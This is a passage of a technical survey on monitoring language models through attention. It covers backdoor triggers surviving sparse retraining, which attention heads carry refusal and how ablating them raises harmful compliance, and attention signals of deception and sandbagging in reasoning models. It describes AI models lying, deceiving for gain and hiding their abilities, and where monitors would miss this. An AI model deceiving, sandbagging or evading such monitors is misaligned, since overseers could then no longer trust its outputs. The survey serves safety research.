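Gao and colleagues, however, found that mostly the same tokens are hard to predict for ordinary and weight-sparse models. The correlation was about as high as between two ordinary models trained from different random starting points. This is reassuring about common behaviour, but an ordinary model and a weight-sparse one could still differ in how they respond to one rare phrase.

### What an average loss can hide

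The cap on loss applies to an average over all tokens, and an average is a poor guard for rare behaviour. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a link that retraining removes, and the loss on that token rises by 5 nats. Its probability falls by a factor of about 148, for example from 0.99 to 0.007, so the behaviour is effectively gone. The average loss rises by

5 / 10,000 = 0.0005

The cap lets average loss rise by 0.02 nats per token for GPT-2, which is forty times as much, and by 0.05 for OLMo-7B, which is a hundred times as much. GPT-2 would reach its cap if its loss rose by 5 nats on one token in every 250 and stayed the same on all the others.

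A useful head can have little effect on the average loss. When Gao and colleagues switched off the output of the head that copies quotation marks, the loss over the whole training data rose by only 0.000147 nats per token. The loss increase allowed for GPT-2 is more than a hundred times larger, although Gao and colleagues used a different model and different data.

The arithmetic shows only what the cap permits. Training removes a link when doing so reduces the penalty by more than it harms prediction, and both effects are small for a rare link. A gate that opens in one text out of 10,000 adds almost nothing to the average number of open gates, so closing it permanently would barely reduce the penalty. A rare link can therefore survive if the training text has enough examples for the model to learn when to open the gate.

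A secret trigger phrase is a harder case. Someone who plants one will probably choose a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text. If so, neither the penalty nor the loss depends on how the model responds to it, and retraining may preserve or remove the response as a by-product of other changes.

#### Distillation and targeted data

Draye and colleagues partly address this with distillation, an extra training term that penalises differences between the retrained model's predictions and the original's. The term measures these differences by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

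Average loss can stay the same because gains on some tokens offset damage on others. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't cancel out this way. For this reason, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) recommends reporting KL divergence for compressed models. The paper points out that adding random noise evenly in both directions to a model's log-probabilities would leave its average loss unchanged but make its text worse.

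KL divergence is still averaged over tokens, though. In the example above, the token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.007 has a divergence of about 4.9 nats. If it is one token in 10,000, it adds only 0.00049 to the mean, so the mean would have to be below 0.00049 to rule out such a change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares the number of tokens on which a model's first choice changes with the square root of the KL divergence. If the two were proportional, reducing the divergence to a hundredth would reduce the number of changed choices only to a tenth.

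It helps much more to distil and test on texts in which the original model refuses, deceives or obeys a planted instruction. If one token in ten in those texts depends on the removed link, the same 5-nat rise increases the average by 0.5 nats, which is 25 times GPT-2's allowance and hard to overlook. But the developer has to know which behaviours to include, so this won't recover a trigger that nobody suspects.

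Training can match the two models' internal states as well as their predictions. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model at each layer. They altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. The effect was weaker in a second task.

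These are early results on very simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of texts about deception, refusal or goal-seeking, which would take less compute than imitating a frontier model on everything. The average would also mainly reflect the behaviours that matter for safety.

### Safety tests of sparsified models

Apparently, no one has published a test of whether retraining for sparse attention preserves or removes unsafe behaviour. Draye and colleagues tested prediction, benchmark performance and retrieval. Testing refusal on their two main models could have revealed little, since neither had been through safety training.

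The nearest evidence comes from compression, in which developers remove weights or store them less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that read both images and text. As Wanda, a standard pruning method, removed more weights, safety at first got worse, and the models' behaviour then shifted sharply when between 30 and 50 percent of the weights had been removed. Storing the weights at lower precision did less harm to refusal. The test counts incoherent output separately from refusals, which matters because a broken model also fails to give harmful help.

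The goal of the pruning also affects the result. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a measure of social bias to the objective used to choose which weights to remove. Across three model families, pruning this way led to fewer unsafe responses than the standard version, both on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. This supports the case for targeted data, but the comparison is between two pruned models and doesn't show that either behaves like the original.

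A model's total score can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study by Hua and colleagues of 50 models with less precise weights. Up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while the overall bias scores changed by less than 2 percent. Responses that the model had been unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) found the same pattern in models with some of their specialised sub-networks removed. Many answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the net change was small.

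Compression removes weights, while sparse post-training removes attention links, so none of these figures carries over directly. They do suggest how to run the missing test. An evaluator should give both models the same harmful prompts and count how many responses change from refusal to compliance and how many change the other way. Comparing totals is not enough, because the original and retrained models could each comply with 50 requests out of 1,000 but not the same 50.

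## Which attention heads carry refusal

Another way to shrink a record is to keep the maps of a few attention heads and discard the rest. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so keeping 20 removes 98 percent of the data. This works only if the remaining heads contain the signal the monitor needs. Refusal of harmful requests is a useful test case because several groups have looked for the heads responsible for it, and their results conflict.

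### Importance scores from ordinary text

Researchers first pruned heads to make models smaller and faster. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off heads in a translation model and in a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, only 8 of 96 heads significantly changed translation quality when removed alone, and four of those removals improved it.

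To remove many heads at once, they needed a ranking. They multiplied each head's output by a mask ξ, which is 1 when the head works normally and 0 when it is off, and defined importance as

I = average over texts of |∂loss/∂ξ|

A head's importance score measures how sharply the prediction loss changes when the head is slightly weakened. The score uses the absolute value of this change for each text, so gains on some texts don't cancel losses on others. When the lowest-scoring heads were removed first, the translation model could lose 20 percent of its heads and BERT 40 percent without noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply beyond those levels.

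In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues gave every head in a translation model's encoder a gate and penalised open gates, as sparse post-training does for links. Each gate is either open for all sentences or closed for all of them. Closing 38 of the 48 heads lowered translation quality by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a standard score that compares a translation with human ones.

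They also scored heads by relevance and confidence. Relevance traces the model's predicted word back to the heads that contributed to it. Confidence is a head's largest attention weight at each position, averaged over many positions. The two scores mostly agreed. The clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence and attended to the rarest words in a sentence. A rule that kept only the heads with the sharpest attention would have dropped it.

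None of these models refused requests even before pruning. But even in a modern chat model, a head that matters only for rare harmful requests would rank low, because the scores average over ordinary text and a large effect in a few texts barely changes the average. The average loss in sparse post-training has the same limitation.

Averaging over harmful requests alone solves that problem, but the derivative can still be misleading. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is 8. One head contributes 9 to the margin and the others together contribute −1. The model refuses with a probability of 0.9997, and slightly weakening the head barely changes this, so its score is only about 0.003. Switching the head off would reduce the margin to −1 and the probability of refusal to 0.27.

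### Scoring heads by their effect on refusal

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, switched heads off and measured how the model's next-token predictions on harmful requests changed. Their Safety Head Important Score (Ships) is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without a given head. Ships doesn't require generating complete answers, so scoring took about 6 GPU-hours instead of an estimated 850.

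However, KL divergence measures only how much the model's output changes when a head is removed, so a head scores high whether removing it makes the model comply, refuse in different words, or write nonsense.

They compared two kinds of ablation:

- **Flattening**, which they call undifferentiated attention, multiplies the head's query or key matrix by a tiny number. All the scores become nearly equal, so each position attends equally to everything it can read.
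- **Shrinking**, which they call scaling contribution, multiplies the value matrix by a tiny number. The attention weights stay the same, but the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

In the "Do not delete" example, shrinking changes the output at the third position from (0.31, 0.90) to about (0, 0). Flattening gives each word a weight of one third and changes the output to (0.37, 3.33). The second number, which comes entirely from "not", becomes almost four times as large. Flattening therefore changes the head's output and may make it stronger.

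When Zhou and colleagues flattened the highest-scoring head, the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B Chat answered rose from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna 7B, which comes from the same base model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

They also looked for heads that matter across a whole dataset. For this, they collected the model's final-layer activations for all the requests and measured how far removing a head rotated the main directions in them. An algorithm called Sahara then built up a group of heads one at a time. The table shows how much the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 rose, averaged over groups of one to five heads:

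| Heads chosen for | Ablation | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | Flattening | +0.68 | +0.63 |
| The whole dataset | Shrinking | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Each request | Flattening | +0.46 | +0.50 |
| Each request | Shrinking | +0.22 | +0.30 |

The ten heads ranked highest under flattening barely overlapped with the ten ranked highest under shrinking. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads found by flattening extract the information that makes a request recognisable as harmful. They suspect that some safety heads look unimportant under shrinking because the rest of the model can work without their output.

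In Llama 2, the most influential single head was head 26 in layer 2. A Stream record that leaves out the three dense layers to save space would lose this head's attention map.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

A year later, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by what they write instead of what happens without them. They used the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. If r is this direction and O is the head's output at the last token of the prompt, the score is

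s = |O · r| / ‖r‖

Researchers tested four chat models on 50 harmful requests, ranking the attention heads separately for each request and switching off the highest-ranked ones. Harmful answers became much more common after they switched off a moderate number of heads. With 50 heads off, about 5 percent of the total, Llama 3 8B gave detailed answers to requests it had refused before.

Because the score uses an absolute value, a head that writes strongly against refusal also ranks high. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal. Weakening 3 percent of them brought the chance of a harmful answer below 10 percent. Someone choosing heads for a monitor would want both kinds, but should record which is which.

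Removing more heads also makes refusals harder to count. With 200 heads removed, 46 percent of Qwen 7B's replies expressed uncertainty about what the user meant. Huang and colleagues treat these replies as confusion, not as a return of caution.

They then tried to make refusal less dependent on a few heads. They trained each model on 256 harmful instructions paired with its own responses, switching off each head with a probability of one half. They also trained it on harmless instructions with all heads on, to preserve its other abilities. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as they removed the top-ranked heads.

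The retrained models also resisted attempts to get around their refusals. Under four attack methods, the original models gave harmful answers 38 to 100 percent of the time. After retraining, the rate was at most 2 percent for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, but still 21 percent for Qwen 2 under one method. Retraining didn't make the models more reluctant in general. Llama 3 refused 60 percent of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 63 percent before retraining.

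These results compare the retrained models with the originals, so any difference could come from switching off heads, from the extra training on refusals, or from both. A control model given the same training with all heads on would isolate the effect of switching off heads.

Spreading refusal across many attention heads makes it more robust, but a monitor that records only the top 20 heads then covers less of it. A developer who does this would need to keep more attention maps, or choose the heads again after retraining.

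### Why the results conflict

Huang and colleagues found safety-critical heads mainly in the middle and later layers, while Zhou and colleagues found them mainly in early ones. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), switching off up to 20 heads labelled safety-critical eliminated at most one refusal in each of three models, including Llama 3.

The difference in location probably comes from how the heads were ranked. An early head can help the model detect a harmful request without writing along the refusal direction, and later heads might write along it in response. Ships with flattening would find the early heads, and projecting onto the refusal direction would find the later ones.

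*How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in models given politically sensitive prompts. One head in layer 17 attended to the sensitive word, and heads in later layers amplified the signal it wrote. The later heads attended mostly to formatting and position tokens, so a record of only their attention maps would show that they were active but not which word had triggered them. Switching off the layer-17 head partly weakened five of the six later heads tested, which suggests that the response depends on many components.

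The choice of ablation seems to explain much of the rest. Switching a head off is close to shrinking its output. When Zhou and colleagues chose heads for a whole dataset, shrinking also had almost no effect. Their large effects came from flattening. But shrinking worked when they chose heads for each request, and switching heads off worked when Huang and colleagues ranked heads for each request. A fixed list of heads may miss the ones that a particular request depends on.

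Differences between models may contribute, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 appears on both sides. The number of heads switched off matters too, since Huang and colleagues disabled as many as 200.

#### Compensation by other heads

Heads can also matter to refusal even when removing them has no visible effect, because later parts of a model can compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost support for the model's answer. They warn against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

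Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the score of the correct next token without going through later components:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. It also depended on whether the head's output was replaced with zeros, its average or its output on another text.

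Self-repair could hide a refusal head. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal margin is above zero, the margin is 4, and twenty heads contribute 3.5 of it. If later layers restore 70 percent of the loss, removing the heads lowers the margin by 1.05, to 2.95. Without repair, it would fall to 0.5. The model refuses in both cases, so a count of refusals would show no change even though the heads supplied most of the margin.

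It helps to know whether compensating heads can be detected before other heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three heads contribute heavily to producing the name. Removing them lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

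They proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in the intact model. No score based on each head's activity, its derivative or its removal alone can then tell them apart. Their method compares two effects for each candidate head u, given a set S of main heads:

growth = (effect of removing u when S is gone) − (effect of removing u when S is present)

An irrelevant head has no effect whether S is present or removed, while a backup becomes important once S is removed. This score identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score that used only the intact model.

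Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like backup is always active. They had four chat models judge statements true or false, and weakened the main signal by degrees instead of deleting it. Let λ be 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. A later component's contribution to the verdict was then close to a straight line:

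contribution = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ always opposes the main signal. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. Of the 81 components that the main signal could reach, 52 had a negative γ and 16 reinforced the signal. The GPT-2 results in *Copy Suppression* (2023) partly fit this account. Two heads that normally suppress the right name accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair in the naming task.

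If Ahmad and colleagues are right, choosing heads in advance is more feasible than the dormant-backup proof suggests, because a counterweight leaves traces in the intact model. They partly predicted the size of γ from the model's weights alone. They also argue that the usual ablations all make the same change in different amounts, without controlling the amount. Flattening may do the same, and a large change could push a model towards compliance instead of only removing what makes it refuse.

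None of these self-repair experiments measured refusal, so compensation is only a plausible explanation for the missing effect. To test it, researchers could switch off the 20 heads while holding all later heads at their original outputs, and measure the refusal margin as well as the number of refusals. A large fall in the margin would point to compensation, but if the margin barely moved, the 20 heads probably contributed little in the first place.

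Self-repair can affect which heads a pruned record keeps, although pruning a saved record doesn't trigger self-repair. If removing a head has little effect because other heads compensate, it gets a low ablation score, and its attention map may be missing from the record even though the head took part in the refusal.

### Heads with several functions

Even a correctly identified refusal head may do other things in other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for exploring what an attention head does across a wide range of text. The researchers used it on heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku previously studied on narrow tasks, and concluded that a head's behaviour across all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

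One early head was known for measuring how long a line of text is. HeadVis showed three separate behaviours:

- It attends from one line break to the previous one, which is the behaviour already known.
- It attends between the pieces of a long word, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It attends between the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. It does this strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that the examples hadn't revealed.

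Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. It seems to find and copy content that the model has marked as relevant, whether the text is a quiz or a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced.

The least clear-cut case was a head that attends from a country to a city outside it. In 98 percent of 185 sentences that each listed four cities in a country and one foreign city, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia, with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast"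 with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08.

A refusal head could mislead a monitor in the same ways. It might be active in a harmless text because it also has another function. It might also attend to an unremarkable word that holds information from a suspicious one, and tracing that information back would require the earlier head's attention map.

Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone, but they have no confirmed example in a real language model. If such behaviours are common, selecting individual heads would break these behaviours up. Researchers can now examine more heads for themselves, as *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

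### What selected heads can tell a monitor

When a kept refusal head is active on a request similar to those used to select it, its attention map shows which positions it read from, and its output shows whether it pushed towards refusal. Some evidence also suggests that selections carry over to similar data. Huang and colleagues found that several heads ranked near the top for all 50 of their requests, and Michel and colleagues found that the effects of removing heads correlated above 0.5 between two datasets.

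A selection of heads can also carry over to new formats. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers used one set of answer labels to choose 32 heads that influence whether a model reports the position of a signal injected into its activations. They then reused these heads with five other sets. On average across the six label sets, the heads still controlled the reports in all three models tested. But changing the labels is a smaller step than going from a blunt harmful request to a long agent session with a planted instruction.

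We can infer much less from the monitor when the kept heads show little activity. Another head may have carried the refusal, or the request may differ in a relevant way from those used to select the heads. Suppose a head is needed to refuse only 1 percent of harmful requests, perhaps those in one language. A random sample of 50 harmful requests has about a 60 percent chance of containing none of them (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), so the selection could easily leave that head out.

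A developer can reduce these risks by choosing heads based on tests with several kinds of harmful request and more than one type of ablation, and by searching for backup heads after removing the main ones. The developer could also store how far each head's output points along the refusal direction at every token, which would take about 205 MB for 1,024 heads and 100,000 tokens. A supervisor could then use unusual values to decide which discarded attention maps to recompute.

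These numbers cover only refusal. Pruning based on a dataset of refusals can remove heads associated with deception or heads that track whose instructions the model is following, and a monitor may need those heads most when the model doesn't refuse.

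## Attention signals of deception and sandbagging

A model that deceives its user often appears to do as asked, so its refusal heads may show little activity. Researchers have therefore looked for other heads that influence lying, usually by telling a model to lie and then changing its internals. Newer studies look at models that deceive without being told to and models that hide what they can do.

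### Heads that influence instructed lying

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, gave Llama 2 70B easy true-or-false statements and told it either to be honest or to lie. On scientific facts, it was right 96 percent of the time when told to be honest and 4 percent when told to lie. They used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of a model into another. Copying the outputs of all the attention heads in five layers from the honest run into the lying one raised accuracy to 64 percent. Copying the outputs of only 46 of those heads, 0.9 percent of the model's total, raised it to 83 percent, perhaps because some of the others work against honest answers.

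The 46 heads were chosen using just 50 statements and one pair of prompts. With the same prompts, the heads worked less well on inventions and chemical elements, where accuracy rose to only 40 and 46 percent, respectively.

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) switched off 12 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which reduced false answers to roughly the rate at which the model gets such questions wrong by accident. They chose the heads one at a time, each time picking the one whose removal reduced lying most, so a different set of 12 might work too.

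Huan and colleagues also tested particular links. Chat models place a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the answer. When the model has been told to lie, these tokens read from the subject of the question (such as "Australia") around layer 10 and from words like "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The last token then reads from the formatting tokens around layer 13. Blocking these links disrupted the lying, but it doesn't reveal their attention weights, so top-k might keep or drop them.

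A Stream record would also be too coarse here. The prompt is about 20 tokens long and could fit inside a single 32-token block, so the record couldn't show whether the model read "lie" or "Australia".

The attention heads involved in lying may not be specific to it. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, measured the direction that separates true from false statements in a model's activations, once under honest prompts and once under lying prompts. The two directions nearly match in early layers but rotate until they point almost opposite ways in later ones. Copying the average outputs of a handful of middle-layer heads from lying runs into honest runs reproduced most of the effect on the answer, while copying those of the same number of random heads had almost no effect. But the same kind of rotation appeared when the model had to describe left and right from another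 person's viewpoint. A monitor built on this rotation could flag any task that requires converting one answer into another.

A supervisor may also be able to detect instructed deception without attention maps. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. The best probes were more than 90 percent accurate. When they removed the direction a probe used and trained another, the new probe often worked as well. They found about 20 such directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. Because the signal is present in so many directions in the activations, losing some attention links from the record would matter less.

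### Deception without instructions

All these models were told to deceive. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, instead put reasoning models in situations where deception would pay, and recorded what they did. They used five environments:

- **Bluff.** A player lays cards face down and announces their rank. The move is deceptive if any card doesn't match.
- **Maze Guide.** A guide who can see the whole maze earns money for every instruction. Recommending a move off the shortest path is deceptive.
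- **Investment Advisor.** The product with the highest commission has the lowest expected return and the highest risk. Recommending it is deceptive.
- **Car Sales.** A seller knows of defects in a car. Concealing them or playing them down is deceptive.
- **Offer Negotiation.** A job candidate can claim to have a better offer from another company. The claim is deceptive if no such offer exists.

The labels come from the game state, not human judgement. For each starting state, Merrill and Srivastava sampled several responses and kept one honest and one deceptive example, which gave them 100,000 reasoning traces from four models.

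To find where a trace turns deceptive, they used resampling, as Bogdan and colleagues did for thought anchors:

1. They cut the trace after a sentence and let the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that end in deception is the deception rate at that sentence.
2. They used a binary search to find where this rate first exceeds one half.
3. They tested more sentences around the largest jump, for eight rounds.

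If the rate rises by more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next, they call that point a deceptive commitment juncture. The threshold is about three times the sampling error of the difference, which is at most 0.10 with 50 continuations.

In one game of Bluff, the model considers whether to wait before revealing its cards. The juncture comes at the next sentence, which begins "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is". People could often see the change too. The majority predicted deception in 26 percent of cases after reading up to the sentence before a juncture, and in 79 percent after reading the juncture sentence as well.

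Many deceptive traces have no juncture. The share with one ranges from 16 percent in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to 58 percent in R1-Distill Qwen-7B. In traces without one, the deception rate may rise gradually or be high from the start, so a monitor that looks for sudden commitment would miss them.

### Predicting commitment from attention

Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to recognise junctures from the text so far, using three families of features:

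- **Text features** count words and pairs of words.
- **Activation features** use the final layer's activations at the last token of the current sentence.
- **Attention features** describe where that last token attends and how this has changed since earlier sentences.

The attention features include grounding, which compares the attention going to two parts of the text. If A(X) is the total attention from the last token to part X, and |X| is the number of tokens in X, then

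grounding = (A(X)/|X|) / (A(X)/|X| + A(Y)/|Y|)

For example, if the 15 tokens of the current sentence receive 0.30 of the attention and the 20 tokens of the previous one receive 0.10, the averages per token are 0.02 and 0.005. Grounding in the current sentence is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. Other attention features measure concentration, meaning how few tokens receive most of the attention. Transition features compare any of these values with its value at earlier sentences.

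The researchers trained each classifier on four environments and tested it on the fifth. These are the average AUROCs for deceptive junctures, with the three R1-Distill models listed by their short names:

| Features | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the current sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Raw activations | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
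| All attention features | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Grounding | 0.672 | 0.648 | 0.721 | 0.693 |
| Changes in grounding | 0.674 | 0.638 | 0.720 | 0.715 |
| Concentration | 0.628 | 0.573 | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Changes in concentration | 0.625 | 0.610 | 0.666 | 0.678 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

Words were almost useless in a new environment, probably because each environment has its own vocabulary. Attention did better than raw activations in three of the four models, and combining the two usually did best.

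Because the attention features draw on every layer and the activation features use only the last one, this doesn't show that attention maps hold more information than activations. Boxo and colleagues found that their probes worked best about two thirds of the way through the model, so activations from a middle layer might have performed as well as the attention features.

Where the model attends was a better predictor than how concentrated its attention is. Merrill and Srivastava also conclude that changes between sentences matter most, but the scores support this only weakly, since grounding and changes in grounding did about equally well. Their other evidence is that transition features made up 72 to 86 percent of the total importance in classifiers trained on one environment. But they define five transition measures for each static feature. If they computed all five every time, 83 percent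 of all features would be transition features, so these would have roughly that share of the importance even if they were no more useful than static ones.

The classifiers are too weak to serve as alarms on their own. If the scores for junctures and for other sentences followed normal distributions with equal spread, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.729 would catch about 7 percent of junctures at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

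Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge other limits. The environments are simplified, and the labels don't establish intent. In Maze Guide, an honest mistake about the shortest path counts as deception. The findings also come from only four models, none close to the current frontier.

### Which of these features survive pruning

The classifiers used full attention maps, so their accuracy on pruned ones is unknown. Some of the effects follow from the arithmetic, however.

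Top-k changes the share of attention going to any part of the text by at most the tail mass τ, whether or not the remaining weights are rescaled. A change in that share between two sentences can therefore be off by at most the sum of their tail masses:

error in the change ≤ τ₁ + τ₂

For example, suppose the tail mass is 0.10 at both sentences. In the full maps, the share of attention going to the current sentence rises from 0.20 to 0.30 at the juncture, but the extra 0.10 consists entirely of weak links. Top-k removes those links, so the share is 0.20 at both sentences, or 0.22 at both after rescaling.

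The bound can be loose at the text lengths in this study, where traces average roughly 400 to 1,000 words, depending on the model. Fan and Tan found an average tail mass of 20 percent for GPT-2 with 32 links per position. If both sentences had that tail mass, only a shift of more than 40 percentage points would be certain to show after pruning.

Grounding is a ratio, so pruning can change it by more than the tail mass τ. Suppose an attention sink takes 0.90 of the weight, the current sentence 0.06 and the previous sentence 0.04. If the two sentences are equally long, grounding in the current sentence is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. Suppose also that two strong links carry 0.05 of the current sentence's 0.06, and the other links outside the sink are weak. If top-k keeps only the sink and those two links, the tail mass is 0.05, but grounding rises from 0.6 to 1. For two parts of equal length that together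 receive a share m of the attention, grounding can change by up to τ/m.

These are worst cases. If the weak links are spread over the text similarly for both sentences, most of the error cancels when the classifier compares them. A developer could also retrain the classifier on pruned maps, which would correct for distortions that occur in every text. Neither this cancellation nor retraining would recover a shift confined to the dropped links.

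Pruning may cause the largest errors in features that compare a sentence's value with the lowest value so far. These comparisons, and similar ones with the highest value, were among the most important features in the study. If pruning removes every link to some part of the text at one early sentence, the minimum falls to zero, and all later sentences are compared with zero even if pruning does no damage there.

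Pruning affects some concentration features more than others. A thousand links with a weight of 0.0001 each together hold only 10 percent of the attention, but they add about 0.92 nats to its entropy, a standard measure of spread. They barely affect the sum of the squared weights, which the study also used. This matters less because concentration features were the less useful kind.

Removing whole heads could do more damage than removing weak links. Merrill and Srivastava combined the heads by taking the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each feature. If 31 heads show a change of 0.02 and one shows a change of 0.50, dropping that one head lowers the mean from 0.035 to 0.02 but the maximum from 0.50 to 0.02. A classifier that relies on the maximum would then lose the signal.

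A Stream record would be a poor source for any of these features because it contains no attention weights. Grounding also depends on telling neighbouring sentences apart, but a 32-token block often covers parts of two or more sentences, since sentences in these traces average 9 to 15 words.

Calculating the features before pruning would be safer, and it requires only one row of each map per sentence. For a trace of 70 sentences and a model with 1,024 heads, the attention from each sentence's last token to every sentence so far is about 2.5 million numbers, or 5 MB. The full maps of a 1,300-token text would take about 3.5 GB. The 5 MB would be enough to reproduce the grounding features and their changes exactly, and a few more numbers per row would be enough to measure concentration.

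### Heads that influence commitment

Merrill and Srivastava also looked for heads that help cause the deceptive sentence. At each juncture, they paired the deceptive sentence with an honest continuation of the same text. They then estimated the effect of replacing each head's output with its output in the honest version:

effect ≈ sum over tokens of (honest output − deceptive output) · gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the deceptive sentence becomes less likely as the head's output changes. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of every head without a separate run for each.

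Using examples from Bluff, they chose the smallest tested group of top-ranked heads that at least halved the likelihood of the deceptive sentence, measured as an average probability per token. The groups contained 0.8 to 8.3 percent of each model's heads. On new games of Bluff, patching them lowered the likelihood by 45 to 75 percent. The table shows the average reduction in the other environments, along with two controls:

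| Model | Heads patched | Honest outputs | Deceptive outputs from other traces | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 | 53% | 19% | 13% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 | 48% | 21% | 11% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 | 31% | 21% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 77% | 69% | 29% |

The control with deceptive outputs matters because replacing a head's output with almost anything can make one exact sentence less likely. In the Qwen models, honest outputs reduced the sentence's likelihood more than twice as much as deceptive outputs did. In GPT-OSS-20B, deceptive outputs produced most of the same reduction, so the evidence that its 128 heads carry something specific to honesty is much weaker.

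Making a sentence less likely also doesn't necessarily make the model less deceptive, since it could say the same thing in other words. The researchers checked this in R1-Distill Qwen-7B by adding an honest-minus-deceptive direction to the selected heads for the first 50 tokens after the cut. The deception rate fell from 63 to 52 percent. They expect stronger or longer steering to reduce it further, since the model can commit to deception again once steering stops.

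Before discarding the attention maps of all but these eight heads, a developer would need to train and test a classifier on those eight alone. The classifiers used features from all heads, so their scores don't apply to the smaller record. Patching replaces a head's output, so it gives little evidence about whether the head's attention map contains a useful warning.

### Sandbagging and networks of heads

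*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies sandbagging with a different kind of graph, in which each node is an attention head. Two heads are strongly connected if their outputs vary together across many questions. The edges don't represent links between words, and the method doesn't use attention maps.

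They gave four models 400 multiple-choice questions under two prompts. One told the model to answer correctly, and the other gave it an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded every head's output at the last token before the answer. A method called SVCCA then reduced the outputs of each pair of heads to a set of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, which they combined into one edge weight:

weight = −½ × sum of log(1 − ρ²)

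A correlation of 0.9 adds 0.83 to the weight, while a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.05. The strongest 25 percent of pairs were kept and treated as equal, and the rest were dropped.

They then divided the heads into groups with dense internal connections, using four different grouping methods. In all 16 combinations of model and method, heads had fewer connections within their own group when the model was sandbagging. As a share of all possible connections, the average fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, or about 6 to 18 percent of its level when the model was honest.

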